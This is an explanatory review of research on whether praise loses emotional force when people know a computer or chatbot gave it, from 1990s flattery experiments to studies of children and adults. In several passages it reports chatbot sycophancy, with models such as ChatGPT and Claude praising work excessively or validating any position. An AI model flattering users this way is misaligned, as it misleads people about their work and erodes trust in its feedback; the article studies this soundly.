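# Does knowing that praise comes from a machine weaken its emotional effect?

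## What it would mean for praise to lose its effect

Computer programs have praised people in psychology experiments since the 1990s, and chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude now compliment their users in ordinary conversation. Users generally know that no person wrote the compliment, but researchers disagree about how much this matters. Some expect people to respond to praise from a machine much as they would to the same words from a friend or a teacher. Others expect the words to have less effect once the listener believes that nobody means them. The disagreement matters in practice because some laws now require chatbots to tell users that they are not human.

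In *I thought AI's constant praise was annoying*, a feature for the technology site TechRadar, Caddy (2026) quotes a chatbot user: "I find it sycophantic, but it gives me dopamine hits." Sycophancy is an AI model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate its user more than the facts warrant. This user knows the praise comes from a machine and thinks poorly of the machine's judgement, but the praise still feels good. One user's report can't establish whether it feels as good as praise from a person would.

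### Praise, flattery and validation

Praise is a positive judgement of a person's qualities, effort or work. In their review *The Effects of Praise on Children's Intrinsic Motivation* (2002), the psychologists Henderlong and Lepper adopted an older definition: "positive evaluations made by a person of another's products, performances, or attributes". The words "made by a person" mattered little in studies of parents and teachers. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues drew on the same definition in *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) but left out those words to include praise from chatbots.

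Validation means telling people that their feelings, views or actions are understandable or right. In an example from Vennemeyer and colleagues, "I understand why you feel that way" validates an emotion, while "That is a brilliant insight" praises the user's thinking. A chatbot can do either without the other, and it can praise someone lavishly while disagreeing with them.

Flattery is insincere or unearned praise. Wording alone does not show whether praise is flattery. Vennemeyer and colleagues collected replies from the model Claude Sonnet 4.6 to simulated users who had each solved a simple sum. They judged "Great job working through the problem!" fair for a five-year-old and "Great work!" excessive for an engineer. By their measure, 12 to 32 per cent of answers from four models contained excessive praise.

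A compliment can change how a person feels at that moment, what they think of whoever gave it, or what they go on to believe and do. One of these effects can weaken without the others. Caddy's interviewee reports a feeling. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026), which analyzes what ChatGPT users write about sycophancy, records a complaint about belief. Because ChatGPT would validate any position, users found its feedback meaningless and could not tell which answers to trust. One person could report both, enjoying a compliment but learning nothing from it.

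The same split between what people report and what they do appears with human praise. Henderlong and Lepper discuss a 1999 meta-analysis, a statistical pooling of many experiments, in which verbal rewards raised the interest that both children and college students reported in a task. Only the college students also chose to do more of it when they were free to stop. In much of the early research on praise from computers, people rated the computer. Those ratings measure people's opinion of the source and don't show how the praise felt.

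### The four-cell comparison

The label effect is the difference in response between readers who are told that a person wrote a message and readers who are told that an AI wrote the same message. *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* describes an experiment of this kind, in which every participant received an empathetic reply written by an AI, with a randomly chosen author label. Participants rated the replies as more empathetic when they were labeled as human-written.

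A label effect does not show that praise has lost force. People may respond more coolly to everything a machine tells them, praise included. To isolate praise, researchers need to know how much better it does than neutral feedback from the same source. Blunting is the shortfall in that gain when the source is a machine:

**Blunting = (praise − neutral, human source) − (praise − neutral, machine source)**

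The following invented ratings represent how good people feel, on a scale from 1 to 7, after feedback they believe comes from a person or from a machine.

| Invented ratings | Person | Machine, case A | Machine, case B |
|---|---|---|---|
| After praise | 6.0 | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| After neutral feedback | 4.5 | 4.2 | 3.7 |
| Gain from praise | 1.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Blunting | | 0.5 | 0 |

In case A, praise from a person raises the rating by 1.5 points and praise from a machine raises it by 1.0, so blunting is 0.5. In case B, the rating after machine praise is the same 5.2, still 0.8 below the rating after human praise. But the rating after neutral feedback is also 0.8 lower when the feedback comes from a machine, so praise from either source adds 1.5 points and blunting is zero. Blunting also equals the label effect on praise minus the label effect on neutral feedback, which is 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5 in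 case A and 0.8 − 0.8 = 0 in case B.

Someone who saw only the top row of the table could not tell the two cases apart. Most researchers have roughly this problem because their studies fill only two of the four cells. Some compare praise labeled as human with praise labeled as AI but include no neutral feedback. Others, as in the 1997 experiment with a flattering computer, compare praise with neutral feedback from a machine but include no human source. That design can show that machine praise works, but not whether human praise would have worked better. Even research on human praise has similar gaps. Henderlong and Lepper complain that many experiments had no unpraised group, so a child's growing interest in a task might have had another cause.

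*Altered neural processing of evaluative feedback from presumed conscious AI* (Peters, Ohlsen and colleagues, 2026) used a fuller design. The researchers gave 40 people positive, neutral and negative feedback that supposedly came from another participant, from ChatGPT or from an AI "capable of conscious processing". Every participant saw every combination, so the researchers could check directly whether the gain from praise depended on the sender. They detected no such dependence in how pleasant the feedback felt, how arousing it was or how the brain responded. However, feedback of every kind was more arousing and drew a stronger brain response when it supposedly came from a person rather than ChatGPT, though it felt no more pleasant.

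Even with all four cells filled, blunting is harder to measure than a label effect. If the same number of participants is split equally into separate groups, an estimate of blunting from four groups has twice the margin of error of an estimate of the label effect from two. Researchers therefore need about four times as many people to measure blunting equally well, and a small experiment that finds no blunting is only weak evidence that there is none.

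Researchers also have to decide what counts as neutral. Henderlong and Lepper treat "That's right" as plain acknowledgement, while Vennemeyer and colleagues treat "That's correct" as very faint praise. A warmer neutral message will make the gain from praise look smaller.

People may also not believe the label. In *Same Feedback, Different Source* (2026), 46 per cent of the computing learners whose feedback was attributed to a human teaching assistant did not find this credible. Learners who believed it had the best outcomes of any group, while the doubters did worse than learners who knew that their feedback came from an AI. The comparison is exploratory, and people who doubt a label may differ in other ways from those who accept it. Still, this many doubters could lower the average for "human" praise and hide a real difference between the sources.

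### Two expectations about machine praise

The "computers as social actors" view holds that people apply social rules to computers even though they know that computers are machines. Its best-known statement is by the communication researchers Reeves and Nass, in *The Media Equation* (1996). They took established findings about how people treat one another, replaced one of the people with a computer, and ran the experiments again. Psychologists had found that people like praise from others even when it is undeserved, so the corresponding prediction is that people will like a computer that flatters them.

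Reeves and Nass argue that people still respond to social behaviour automatically, without first judging what its source really is. Their explanation is evolutionary. For nearly all of human history, anything that behaved socially was a person, so a brain that responded at once made few mistakes.

Their standard evidence is a study of politeness. Twenty-two people took a lesson from a text-only computer, which then displayed a message that it had done a great job. Half rated its performance on the same machine and half on another machine across the room. Those who used the same machine gave more favourable ratings on 20 of 22 adjectives, much as people are kinder to a colleague's face than behind their back. All the participants were experienced computer users, and all denied being polite to a computer.

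One objection is that participants were being polite to the programmer. Reeves and Nass reply that no participant reported thinking of a programmer. Participants who used two machines also assumed that the same programmer was responsible for both, so politeness to that programmer should have raised the ratings given on either machine.

Nass and Moon (2000), in *Machines and Mindlessness*, attributed such responses to mindlessness, in which people apply social habits without reflection. Reeves and Nass rejected a different explanation, anthropomorphism (seeing human traits in a thing), because their participants did not think computers had feelings. Neither explanation covers all the evidence. Lombard and Xu (2021), in *Social Responses to Media Technologies in the 21st Century*, point to people who laughed when a robot greeted them, which suggests they noticed something odd about the exchange.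 Lombard and Xu propose that mindless responses dominate when a machine offers strong human cues, such as a face or a voice, and that people have to imagine more of the human traits themselves when the cues are weak.

Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, repeated the politeness experiment with 132 people and did not find the effect. Average ratings were 5.7 on both machines, compared with 5.6 and 4.5 in the 1994 original. Heyselaar suspects that the effect occurs only with technology that still feels new, though participants may also have assumed that the two computers shared everything over a network and so been polite to both. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* (2026) accepts the novelty explanation but still predicts social responses to chatbots, because chatbots are new and give far richer social cues than a 1990s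 desktop did.

The rival expectation starts from mind perception, the extent to which people attribute a mind to something. *Self-Expansion Through AI* (2026) sets out the usual division into agency, the capacity to intend, plan and act, and experience, the capacity to sense and feel. On this view, praise matters because it means someone thinks well of you, which isn't true if the source cannot think or feel. Agency and experience may matter for different outcomes. A person who attributes some agency but no experience to a chatbot could accept its verdict on an essay as information and still get little warmth from its enthusiasm.

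A person who knows that the source is a machine may still see a mind in it. In *Your Chatbot Is Not Your Friend*, Gleick describes the biologist Richard Dawkins giving Claude the text of an unpublished novel. Dawkins knew Claude was a machine, but its response seemed to him so subtle and sensitive that he told Claude it was conscious, whether or not it knew. *Mind Perception Influences Perceived AI Companionability* (2026) treats it as an open empirical question whether people need to perceive "someone home" in an AI at all to find it good company.

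If people respond to praise automatically, praise from a machine should have about the same effect as praise from a person, whatever they think about machine minds. But if the effect depends on seeing a mind behind the praise, machine praise should lose much of its effect on people who see no mind in the machine, and little on someone like Dawkins.

The sources differ less sharply over reminders that the speaker is a machine. Reeves and Nass accept that people can reason their way out of an automatic response, as a frightened viewer does by repeating that it is only a movie, but they add that this takes effort, is hard to sustain and makes the plot difficult to follow. A notice that a chatbot is not a person might therefore work at first and then lose its effect as the conversation continues. *High- versus low-anthropomorphic-cue packages and health-information trust* (2026) makes the compatible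 point that telling people a speaker is an AI leaves its face, voice and manner in place, though it may change how people interpret them.

### What makes praise from people work

Human praise often fails too, so a machine's compliment could fail for reasons that have little to do with its source. *How Praise Can Motivate—or Stifle*, an article from the American Federation of Teachers, advises teachers to avoid praise that is untruthful, unearned or meant to control behaviour.

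Henderlong and Lepper treat sincerity as a precondition for effective praise, because a compliment's other qualities hardly matter if children dismiss it as untrue. Very effusive or general praise is easy to dismiss, because a child who hears "You're such an angel!" may remember stealing cookies. Children may also discount praise for hard work when they see no way the speaker could know how hard they worked. A chatbot that receives only a finished essay has no way to know this. Henderlong and Lepper admit that their account of sincerity is largely speculative, because few researchers had tested it.

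The evidence on undeserved praise is firmer. In a 1986 experiment by Meyer and colleagues, which Henderlong and Lepper describe, two learners both heard that their answers were correct, but the teachers praised only one of them. The praised learners tended to conclude that they had done badly on an earlier ability test, and they felt worse than the unpraised learners, even though the praise came from a person. In *The Effects of Praise on Children's Intrinsic Motivation Revisited*, Corpus and Good (2020) describe later findings that children who thought their parents' praise overstated or understated their performance went on to have more depression and lower achievement. Inflated praise such as "That's an incredibly beautiful drawing" also led children with low self-esteem to avoid challenges.

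A machine might have an advantage over a person when it comes to motive. People discount a compliment when they suspect the speaker wants something, although Henderlong and Lepper note that even adults are poor at spotting insincere flattery of themselves. According to Vennemeyer and colleagues, users generally do not suspect an AI of praising them for strategic reasons. A chatbot's compliment could therefore seem both less sincere and less self-serving than a colleague's, and the two effects could cancel out.

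Current chatbots praise work whether or not it deserves it, which would damage a person's reputation just as much. If a teacher called every essay brilliant, students would soon stop caring, and the ChatGPT users who found its feedback meaningless were complaining about the same habit. Someone who shrugs off a chatbot's compliment may therefore be reacting to its record of praising everything. To isolate the effect of knowing the source, researchers have to keep the words and their accuracy the same and vary only who people think is speaking.

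## The 1997 experiment with a flattering computer

In *Silicon sycophants*, Fogg and Nass (1997) had 41 people play a game with a computer that complimented some of them. All the players knew these compliments came from a machine, and some also knew the compliments were meaningless. Fogg and Nass tested two claims: that people are susceptible to flattery from computers, and that this flattery has the same effects as flattery from people. Their results support the first claim much better than the second.

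### The guessing game

*The Effects of the Media Equation on Children* (Chiasson, 2004), a master's thesis in computer science, describes the procedure. Undergraduates who were used to computers each played twelve rounds of an "Animal Game". The player thought of an animal, and the program asked yes-or-no questions before making a guess, which was usually wrong. It then asked the player to suggest a question that would help identify the animal next time. Someone thinking of a penguin might have typed "Is it a bird that can't fly?"

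The program then gave feedback on the player's suggestion. Players in the "sincere praise" group received a compliment. Fogg and Nass had told them several times beforehand that the feedback came from comparing their input with that of hundreds of other players. The "flattery" group also received compliments, but Fogg and Nass had told them that the feedback was random and unrelated to what they typed. In the "generic feedback" group, the program simply asked the player to begin the next round.

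The flattery group had more reason to ignore its compliments than most people who are flattered. A human flatterer has usually seen the work and might mean some of the praise, but these players had heard in advance that the compliments would appear whatever they wrote.

After the twelfth round, the players used ten-point scales to rate how well adjectives described their feelings, the interaction and the computer. Compared with the generic group, the flattered players reported a better mood, thought they had performed better, and rated the interaction and the computer more favourably. According to Chiasson, players who received compliments of either kind also felt more powerful and were more willing to keep working with the computer.

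The sincere praise group and the flattery group gave similar answers. Nass and Yen later wrote in *The Man Who Lied to His Laptop* that players liked the flattering computer as much as the supposedly accurate one and thought it was just as smart, even though the researchers had told them it could not evaluate anyone.

The improvement in self-rated performance is harder to explain than the improvement in mood. People can enjoy a compliment without believing it, but these players rated their own performance more highly after compliments that told them nothing about it. They may have believed the compliments despite the warning. Or the compliments may have put them in a good mood, and people in a good mood may rate everything more generously, including themselves. The experiment can't show which explanation is right.

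The experiment was also small, with 41 people in three groups, or about 14 per group. With groups of that size, researchers have a good chance of detecting a difference only if it is slightly larger than one standard deviation, the usual measure of how much people's ratings vary. This is a serious problem for the finding that flattery and sincere praise had similar effects, because knowing that the compliments were random could have removed a fair part of their effect without the experiment showing it. It matters little for the comparison between flattery and generic feedback, where Fogg and Nass did find differences.

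The generic group is a weak baseline too, because its players received no judgement of their suggestions. Some of the benefit of flattery may have come from simply getting a response to a suggestion. A fourth group that saw a plain acknowledgement after each suggestion would have shown how much the praise itself added.

All these results are ratings. Fogg and Nass acknowledged this limitation in another 1997 paper, *How Users Reciprocate to Computers*, where they wrote that research of this kind had revealed differences in attitudes but had not clearly changed what users did. They therefore ran an experiment with favours instead of compliments. Seventy-six people first used a computer to search for information and got either very useful or mediocre results. Each person then had a chance to help a computer by comparing colours on its screen. People who had received useful results completed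 an average of 11.0 comparisons if they stayed at the same computer, but only 5.9 if they moved to an identical one. Those who stayed also reported feeling happier. So people will do more work for a computer that has helped them, but this experiment did not test the effect of praise.

### Why people dismissed criticism but not praise

Reeves and Nass reported a version of the guessing game in which the computer criticized some players. According to Chiasson's summary, praise and flattery both made players like the computer more and feel better about their own performance. Criticism made players feel worse about themselves and the computer if they believed it was warranted, but players who had been told it was random dismissed it.

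This result makes it less likely that the flattered players in the 1997 experiment forgot or misunderstood the warning. The criticized players had a similar warning and evidently understood it well enough to use it, so it would be odd if only the flattered players had failed to take it in.

The result fits less well with the idea that people respond to computers automatically. If a social response came regardless of what people knew, random criticism should have hurt as much as warranted criticism. Reeves and Nass allow that people can reason their way out of an automatic response if they make the effort. Someone who has just read criticism has a good motive to make that effort and remember that the criticism is random, while someone who has just read praise does not. This explanation fits the results and the older finding that people dismiss criticism from one another when they can. But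 it is a guess, because the experiment did not measure whether anyone was making an effort.

If the explanation is right, telling people that a compliment has no basis will not necessarily weaken its effect, because they may not use what they know. The same could be true of telling them that it comes from a machine. The experiment did not test this, because all the players knew they were dealing with a computer and the warning was only about whether the feedback had any basis.

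Nass and Yen drew a lesson about praising people from the flattery results: "don't hesitate to praise, even if you're not sure the praise is accurate." That inference holds only if flattery from a person has the same effect as flattery from a computer. The experiment could not show this, because no person praised the players.

### The missing human flatterer

The experiment had no human flatterer because Reeves and Nass's method was to rerun published experiments with a computer in place of one of the people. Here the computer replaced a tutor who had praised students in an earlier study. Reeves and Nass counted such an experiment as a success if its results matched the original study's.

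Fogg and Nass carefully concluded that flattery from a computer can produce "the same general effects" as the flattery described in the psychology literature. The match is in the direction of the effects, not their size. The earlier studies used different people, tasks and questions, so their numbers can't be compared with those from the animal game. Suppose random compliments from a computer raised a player's mood by one point, and the same compliments from a student in the next room would have raised it by three. The general effect would be the same, but the effect of the machine's praise would be only a third as large.

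The experiment therefore provided data for only the two machine cells of the four-cell comparison. There, praise had an emotional effect even on people who knew it was random.

### Are people responding to the programmer?

According to Chiasson, who cites the philosopher John Searle, critics of the research programme also argued that the computer is only a proxy and that any social response to it is really meant for its programmer. A flattered player would then be pleased because a person had written something kind, and the animal game would provide no evidence about praise from machines.

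In their politeness study, Reeves and Nass based their reply partly on the fact that no participant reported thinking about a programmer. But they also hold that social responses to media are unconscious, and that people therefore can't confirm them when asked. If so, people might be equally unaware of responding to a programmer.

Sundar and Nass (2000), in *Source orientation in human-computer interaction*, tested the objection that people using a computer are ordinarily responding to its programmer. In their first experiment, all the participants had an identical interaction with computers, but the researchers told some that they were dealing with computers and others that they were dealing with the programmers who wrote the software. If the objection were right, mentioning the programmer should have made no difference, but the two groups behaved differently. In the second experiment, Sundar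 and Nass replaced the programmer with a "networker", an imagined person in another room, and again the groups differed.

Reeves and Nass describe a similar study in their book. Each participant took two computer tutorials. One ended by telling them they had done well, and the other by telling them they had done badly. According to Chiasson's summary, participants whose instructions mentioned only computers found the computer friendlier, more effective and more similar to themselves than did participants whose instructions asked them to think about the programmers.

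These experiments are good evidence against the simplest form of the objection, that people are thinking of the programmer all along. They don't show that people respond to a computer as they would to a person. Picturing an absent programmer takes extra effort, and Chiasson reports that it made the experience less pleasant, so the lower ratings may partly reflect the effort. A programmer who wrote the feedback months earlier is also a poor substitute for someone who has just read your answer. Because each participant heard one good evaluation and one bad one, their ratings combine responses to praise and criticism.

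The objection has a further problem with flattery, because whoever programmed the animal game wrote the compliments before the player sat down and could not have known what the player would type. The flattered players had also heard that the compliments would appear at random. Thinking about the programmer would therefore have given them no better reason to feel complimented.

### Identical replies from a "person" and a "computer"

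Comparing machines with people requires a human source, or at least one that participants believe is human. Aharoni and Fridlund (2007), in *Social reactions toward people vs. computers*, criticize many studies of social responses to computers for having no human group. When researchers did include one, they usually found weaker social behaviour toward the computer. Aharoni and Fridlund's examples include a 2002 experiment that Nass himself co-authored, and they note one exception, from 1999.

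In *Media Inequality in Conversation* (2003), Shechtman and Horowitz asked 130 students to imagine that a plane crash had stranded them in the desert and to rank twelve salvaged items by their value for survival. Each student then discussed the ranking by text with a partner. The researchers told some students that the partner was a computer program and others that it was another student in the room next door, but all the replies came from the same script.

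Students who believed they were talking to a person wrote 34.9 words per comment and spent 89 seconds on each, compared with 27.9 words and 72 seconds for those who believed they were talking to a program. The largest difference was in remarks about the relationship between the partners, such as compliments, personal disclosures, advice, concessions and insults. Students who believed their partner was a person made an average of 11.9 such remarks, compared with 2.8 in the other group. Two coders who did not know what the students had been told guessed it correctly from the transcripts 79 per cent of the time.

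These figures describe what people said to their partner, and people have reason to say less to a program, since a joke or a compliment has little point if nobody will read it. Someone could stop complimenting a computer and still enjoy its compliments.

Another part of the experiment is more relevant to how people take what a partner says. Shechtman and Horowitz wrote the script in two tones. The assertive partner gave orders, such as "Put it higher", while the unassertive partner made the same points politely and tentatively. Students noticed the difference in tone to a similar extent whether they thought the partner was a person or a program. But only those who thought it was a person responded to the assertive partner by trying harder to influence it. Students with assertive personalities averaged nearly three hostile remarks to an assertive partner they thought was a person, while most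 other groups averaged fewer than one.

This experiment is set up like a test for blunting, but with bossiness in place of praise. The change in tone had a larger effect when students believed a person was responsible for it, even though they recognized the tone equally well from a program. If praise worked the same way, people could recognize a compliment from a machine and still respond to it less than to one from a person. But bossiness challenges a person's standing in a way that a compliment doesn't, and the experiment recorded what students wrote, not how they felt.

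Aharoni and Fridlund did ask people how they felt. They put 40 students through a mock job interview in which a voice asked ten questions through a loudspeaker. The researchers told half the students that the interviewer was a person whose voice was being filtered to simulate a limited internet connection, and the other half that it was an artificially intelligent program. Both groups heard the same recording, altered to pass for either. At the end, the interviewer told half of each group that they had got the job and the other half that they had not.

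A hidden camera recorded the students while they answered. They smiled during about 13 per cent of the questions from the "human" and 8 per cent of those from the "computer". They also tried to fill silences after 47 per cent of the "human" interviewer's questions, compared with 28 per cent of the "computer" interviewer's. Aharoni and Fridlund suggest that the extra smiles were messages to the interviewer rather than signs of pleasure, like the smiles people make while talking on the telephone. Students with the "human" interviewer did not report feeling any happier, which fits this interpretation.

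News of the job clearly affected some emotions. Accepted students were more curious and excited than rejected ones, and they found the interviewer more likeable. The interviewer's supposed identity had no detectable effect on any of this. The table shows how much more favourably each emotion changed over the interview for accepted students than for rejected ones, based on average ratings on seven-point scales.

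| Gain from acceptance over rejection | "Human" interviewer | "Computer" interviewer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excited | 1.6 | 1.3 | 0.3 |
| Curious | 1.8 | 1.6 | 0.2 |
| Happy | 0.5 | 0.8 | −0.3 |

The last column is similar to a measure of blunting, but it compares good news with bad news instead of neutral feedback. Good news from the computer had slightly less effect on excitement and curiosity and slightly more on happiness. Each of the four groups had about ten students, and ratings typically varied by about 1.5 points, so the margin of error on each difference is roughly two points either way. The results are therefore compatible both with no blunting and with a computer's good news losing most of its effect. Aharoni and Fridlund warn that their tests of what students thought of the interviewer had little statistical power.

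Many of the students also doubted that the human interviewer was real. On a scale from 0 (disbelief) to 1 (belief), students with the "computer" averaged 0.90 and students with the "human" averaged 0.35. If most of the human group suspected they were talking to a machine, their feelings would resemble those of the computer group. Aharoni and Fridlund reply that the label must have worked to some extent, because it changed how much students smiled and talked. But the judges scored that behaviour during the questions, before anyone heard a decision, so it can't show whether students still believed in the human interviewer when they heard the good news.

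## Repeating the flattery experiment with adults and children

Other researchers later repeated Fogg and Nass's 1997 flattery experiment with different games and voices, and with younger players. Like the original, almost none of these experiments included praise from a person, so they can't show whether machine praise is weaker than human praise. In the original, players' mood, their opinion of the computer and their opinion of their own performance all improved. In the later experiments, often only one of these improved, and some players trusted a computer less when it flattered them.

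### Liking a computer but doubting its answers

Players of the animal game had no reason to care whether the computer was right. In *Flattery may get computers somewhere, sometimes*, the communication researcher Lee (2008) gave her players a reason to care by having them answer trivia questions with a computer that they knew might supply wrong answers. Some received only factual feedback, while others also received praise for their performance.

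Miura and Nittono describe how the game worked in *Effects of a computer's messages on the user's feeling and action selection*. Each question had four possible answers. The computer sometimes suggested that the player had chosen wrongly and then showed the question again, so Lee could count how often players changed their answer. The 1997 experiment had no comparable record of what players did.

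Flattery improved women's overall impression of the computer and their rating of its performance when the computer used text and a cartoon character, but not when it spoke in a synthetic voice. Men showed no such benefit. Flattery also made players more suspicious of the computer's feedback and less willing to follow its suggestions, so whether it appeared to help depended on whether liking or changed answers were measured.

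The result for speech is surprising, because a voice is a strong human cue. Lee suggests that synthetic speech may suppress social responses, and the results for gender fit this explanation. Players followed suggestions from male cartoon characters more than from female ones, but the gender of a synthetic voice made no such difference. However, the text version had a cartoon character and the spoken version did not, so the character may have strengthened the effect of flattery rather than the voice weakening it.

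Lee then gave the trivia computer either a recorded human voice or a synthetic one (*The more humanlike, the better*, 2010). Flattery worked no better in the human voice. Regardless of flattery, the human voice led players to rate the computer more favourably and follow its suggestions more often, but only if they were less analytical or relied more on intuition.

If that result is right, a more human voice improves people's response to a computer whether or not it praises them, but doesn't increase the gain from praise. Lee could easily have missed a small difference in that gain between the voices, though. All the players also knew they were dealing with a computer, so a human voice is only a partial substitute for a human source.

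### Is a busy mind easier to flatter?

In *What Triggers Social Responses to Flattering Computers*, Lee (2010) tested two explanations of why people respond socially to computers, mindlessness and anthropomorphism, which make different predictions about flattery.

Xu, Chen and Huang set out her reasoning in *Deep mind in social responses to technologies* (2022). If people respond to flattery because the computer seems human, it should work better when the computer has a humanlike character than when it displays only text. If they respond because they aren't thinking, it should work better on people who think less critically, either by habit or because they are distracted.

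In her first experiment, Lee varied the character and compared players who were more and less inclined to think analytically. Players gave a computer with a cartoon character better ratings overall, but according to Xu and colleagues the character did not make flattery more effective, which counts against anthropomorphism. The results for analytical thinking also count against mindlessness. If mindlessness were the explanation, less analytical players should have been the easiest to influence, but flattery made them less likely to accept the computer's suggestions and had no such effect on analytical players.

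The second experiment included the distraction test, in which some players had to carry out another task during the game. In general, players found the flattering computer more socially attractive than the one that gave plain comments. They also became more suspicious of its claims and more likely to dismiss its answers. When players had the second task to do, the suspicion and the dismissals disappeared. (Xu and colleagues summarize this result the other way round, with busier players becoming more suspicious, but Lee is clear that distraction removed the suspicion.)

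So doubting the flatterer seems to take attention. Saving effort would not explain why the difference between the two computers vanished, because a busy player who might accept any suggestion for that reason would do so equally with a computer that gave plain comments. The distraction test is convincing only to the extent that busy players noticed the compliments. Lee reports that only the negative effects disappeared, which suggests that they did notice them.

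This result helps with a puzzle from the guessing games, where players dismissed random criticism but not random praise. They may have had no motive to question something pleasant. Lee's players had a motive, because following a bad suggestion could lead them to a wrong answer, and they questioned the computer when they had attention to spare. Even then, its flattery made them like it more. A reminder that a compliment comes from a machine might similarly make people more careful about what they believe without making them like the source less, and only while they are paying attention. Lee's experiments can't confirm this because they included no such reminder. They also mainly measured players' opinions of the computer and decisions about its answers, so they don't show how the praise felt.

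### Can people see a mind without thinking about it?

Lee's test assumes that anthropomorphism is a conscious belief, but Kim and Sundar argue in *Anthropomorphism of computers* (2012) that it need not be. They built versions of a health website that differed in interactivity and in whether they had a humanlike character. According to Xu and colleagues, participants explicitly denied treating the interactive website as humanlike but still attributed personal qualities to it. Kim and Sundar call this "mindless anthropomorphism" and report that it affected how credible people found the site's information.

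If they are right, anthropomorphism and mindlessness are compatible, and Lee could not have separated them by checking which one strengthens the effect of flattery. Their result also makes the mind-perception view harder to test. Researchers usually identify people who see no mind in a machine by asking them, but someone who says a chatbot has no mind may still respond as though it had one.

Xu and colleagues tried to avoid direct questions. They analyzed responses from 834 people with multidimensional scaling, a statistical method that turns judgements of how much things differ into a map where similar things are close together. Researchers can use such a map to see which differences matter to people without drawing their attention to those differences. The team mapped how much various technologies seemed like social beings and how trustworthy they seemed, and mindlessness explained the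 maps better than deliberate thought did. The sample was much larger than in the flattery experiments, but the study concerned trust and social presence in general, and people may respond differently to a compliment about themselves.

### Two more tests with Japanese students

Miura and Nittono, at Hiroshima University, repeated both kinds of flattery experiment and added a computer that criticized its users. These experiments are especially useful here because they include reports of mood.

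In the first experiment, 72 students answered 25 trivia questions with two options each. After 18 of them, the computer told the students whether they were right. It added a compliment for one group, a criticism for another, and nothing for the third. After the other seven, it suggested that the student had chosen the wrong answer and offered a second try.

In the second experiment, 60 students played the animal game after hearing that the feedback was random. Miura and Nittono dropped ten because of extreme answers to the questionnaire, which left 50. The table shows average results from both experiments.

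| | Flattering computer | Plain computer | Critical computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Trivia game** | | | |
| Friendliness of the computer (1–7) | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.2 |
| Answers changed at its suggestion (0–7) | 1.2 | 2.1 | 1.3 |
| **Animal game** | | | |
| Friendliness of the computer (1–7) | 4.6 | 4.6 | 3.7 |
| Player's calmness (3–12) | 8.6 | 7.3 | 7.3 |
| Player's positive mood (3–12) | 6.8 | 6.0 | 6.3 |
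| Player's rating of own performance (1–10) | 4.5 | 4.2 | 3.5 |

Flattery did not make the computer seem friendlier in either game. In the trivia game, it lowered ratings of traits such as responsibility and prudence from 4.1 to 3.5 on a seven-point scale. Some flattered students wrote that the feedback was hard to believe or made them angry, and Miura and Nittono suspect that they took the compliments as sarcasm. In one compliment, the computer told students who had just got an answer wrong that it was surprising to see them miss that question, which is easy to read as a jibe. Flattered students also changed fewer answers than students who got plain feedback. Lee found a difference in the same direction, but Miura and Nittono's was small enough to be due to chance.

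Miura and Nittono wrote simpler compliments for the animal game, and the flattered students were clearly calmer than the others. This was the only clear benefit of praise in the two experiments. In the trivia game, calmness changed by almost the same amount in all three groups.

Flattered students scored 0.9 points higher on positive mood than students who got plain feedback, just over half a standard deviation. With about 17 students per group, a difference of that size could easily be due to chance, so the experiment neither confirmed nor contradicted the better mood that Fogg and Nass reported. Miura and Nittono report that Johnson, Gardner and Wiles found similarly mixed results in 2004, when they repeated the animal game with people who differed in how long they had used computers. Among the long-term users, flattery improved mood and raised ratings of the computer's performance but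 did not make people like the computer more. This fits poorly with the idea that people respond socially only to technology that is new to them.

In Reeves and Nass's account of the 1997 experiment, players dismissed criticism when they knew that it was random. Miura and Nittono also told their students that the feedback was random, but the students still found the critical computer less friendly, probably because they did not fully believe this. When asked afterwards how far the feedback had reflected their performance, the students gave an average answer of 4.9 out of 10. If the players in 1997 also doubted that the feedback was random, some of them may have enjoyed the compliments because they half believed them.

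### Praising children

Children seem likely to respond to praise from a machine, since they readily talk about computers as if computers had thoughts and moods. Chiasson describes a 2000 study in which Campanella Bracken asked children aged eight to ten to read a story on a computer and answer multiple-choice questions about it. Between questions, the computer either praised their efforts or gave neutral feedback. The praised children liked the computer more, thought themselves more capable and remembered more of the story.

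Bracken and Lombard (2004), in *Social Presence and Children*, report what appears to be the same experiment, with 42 children. Their stated aim was to compare responses to praise from a computer and from a teacher, but no teacher took part. They instead compared the children's responses with what earlier research on teachers would predict. The memory result is still valuable, because a child can't remember more of a story just to be polite to a computer. It suggests that praise from a machine can change how children work as well as what they say.

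Chiasson found little sign of such effects. She gave 39 children aged ten to twelve a shorter version of the animal game, with seven rounds. The computer told half of them that their suggested questions were very good, and the other half only that the next round was starting. Both groups were positive about the computer, and Chiasson concluded that written praise was not useful for children of this age. She also ran her experiments with 33 university students, partly to see whether the large effects in earlier studies would reappear. She advised designers that, in general, social touches such as praise are less useful than researchers had thought, and that it is hard to get predictable responses to them.

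Chance alone could explain why the two studies of children got different results. Each had about 20 children per group. If praise raised ratings by half a standard deviation, an experiment of that size would detect the effect only about a third of the time, and only one of two such experiments would detect it nearly half the time. Chiasson considers whether her effects were real but too small to detect.

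The difference in tasks could also matter. The children in Campanella Bracken's study answered questions with right and wrong answers, so they could learn from the praise how well they were doing. The children in Chiasson's study invented questions for a guessing game, and she suspects that social features have little impact during trivial tasks. Also, if children enjoy a game so much that they rate it highly without any praise, praise can't raise their ratings much.

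Some children in Chiasson's unpraised group may have been praised by another computer program shortly before the game, too. Each child did three tasks in varying order, and one was a tutorial that ended by telling every child that they had done a good job.

Age may also explain the difference. According to research that Chiasson cites, children take praise at face value until around eleven, when they begin to doubt praise for easy work. About half of her group had reached that age, while all of Campanella Bracken's children were younger. If age is the reason, the difference would come from growing doubt about praise in general rather than from the praise coming from a machine.

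### Praise for easy work

Adults can take praise for easy work as an insult, because it suggests the speaker expected little of them. Mishra (2006), in *Affective Feedback from Computers and its Effect on Perceived Ability and Affect*, repeated a 1986 experiment by Meyer and colleagues, replacing the human evaluators with computers.

Mishra's participants responded to praise and blame from a computer, but they took both at "face value". Mishra later explained in *AI's Honey Trap* that they responded well to praise even for succeeding at an easy task. They seemed unwilling to think as hard about a computer's intentions as people had about a person's.

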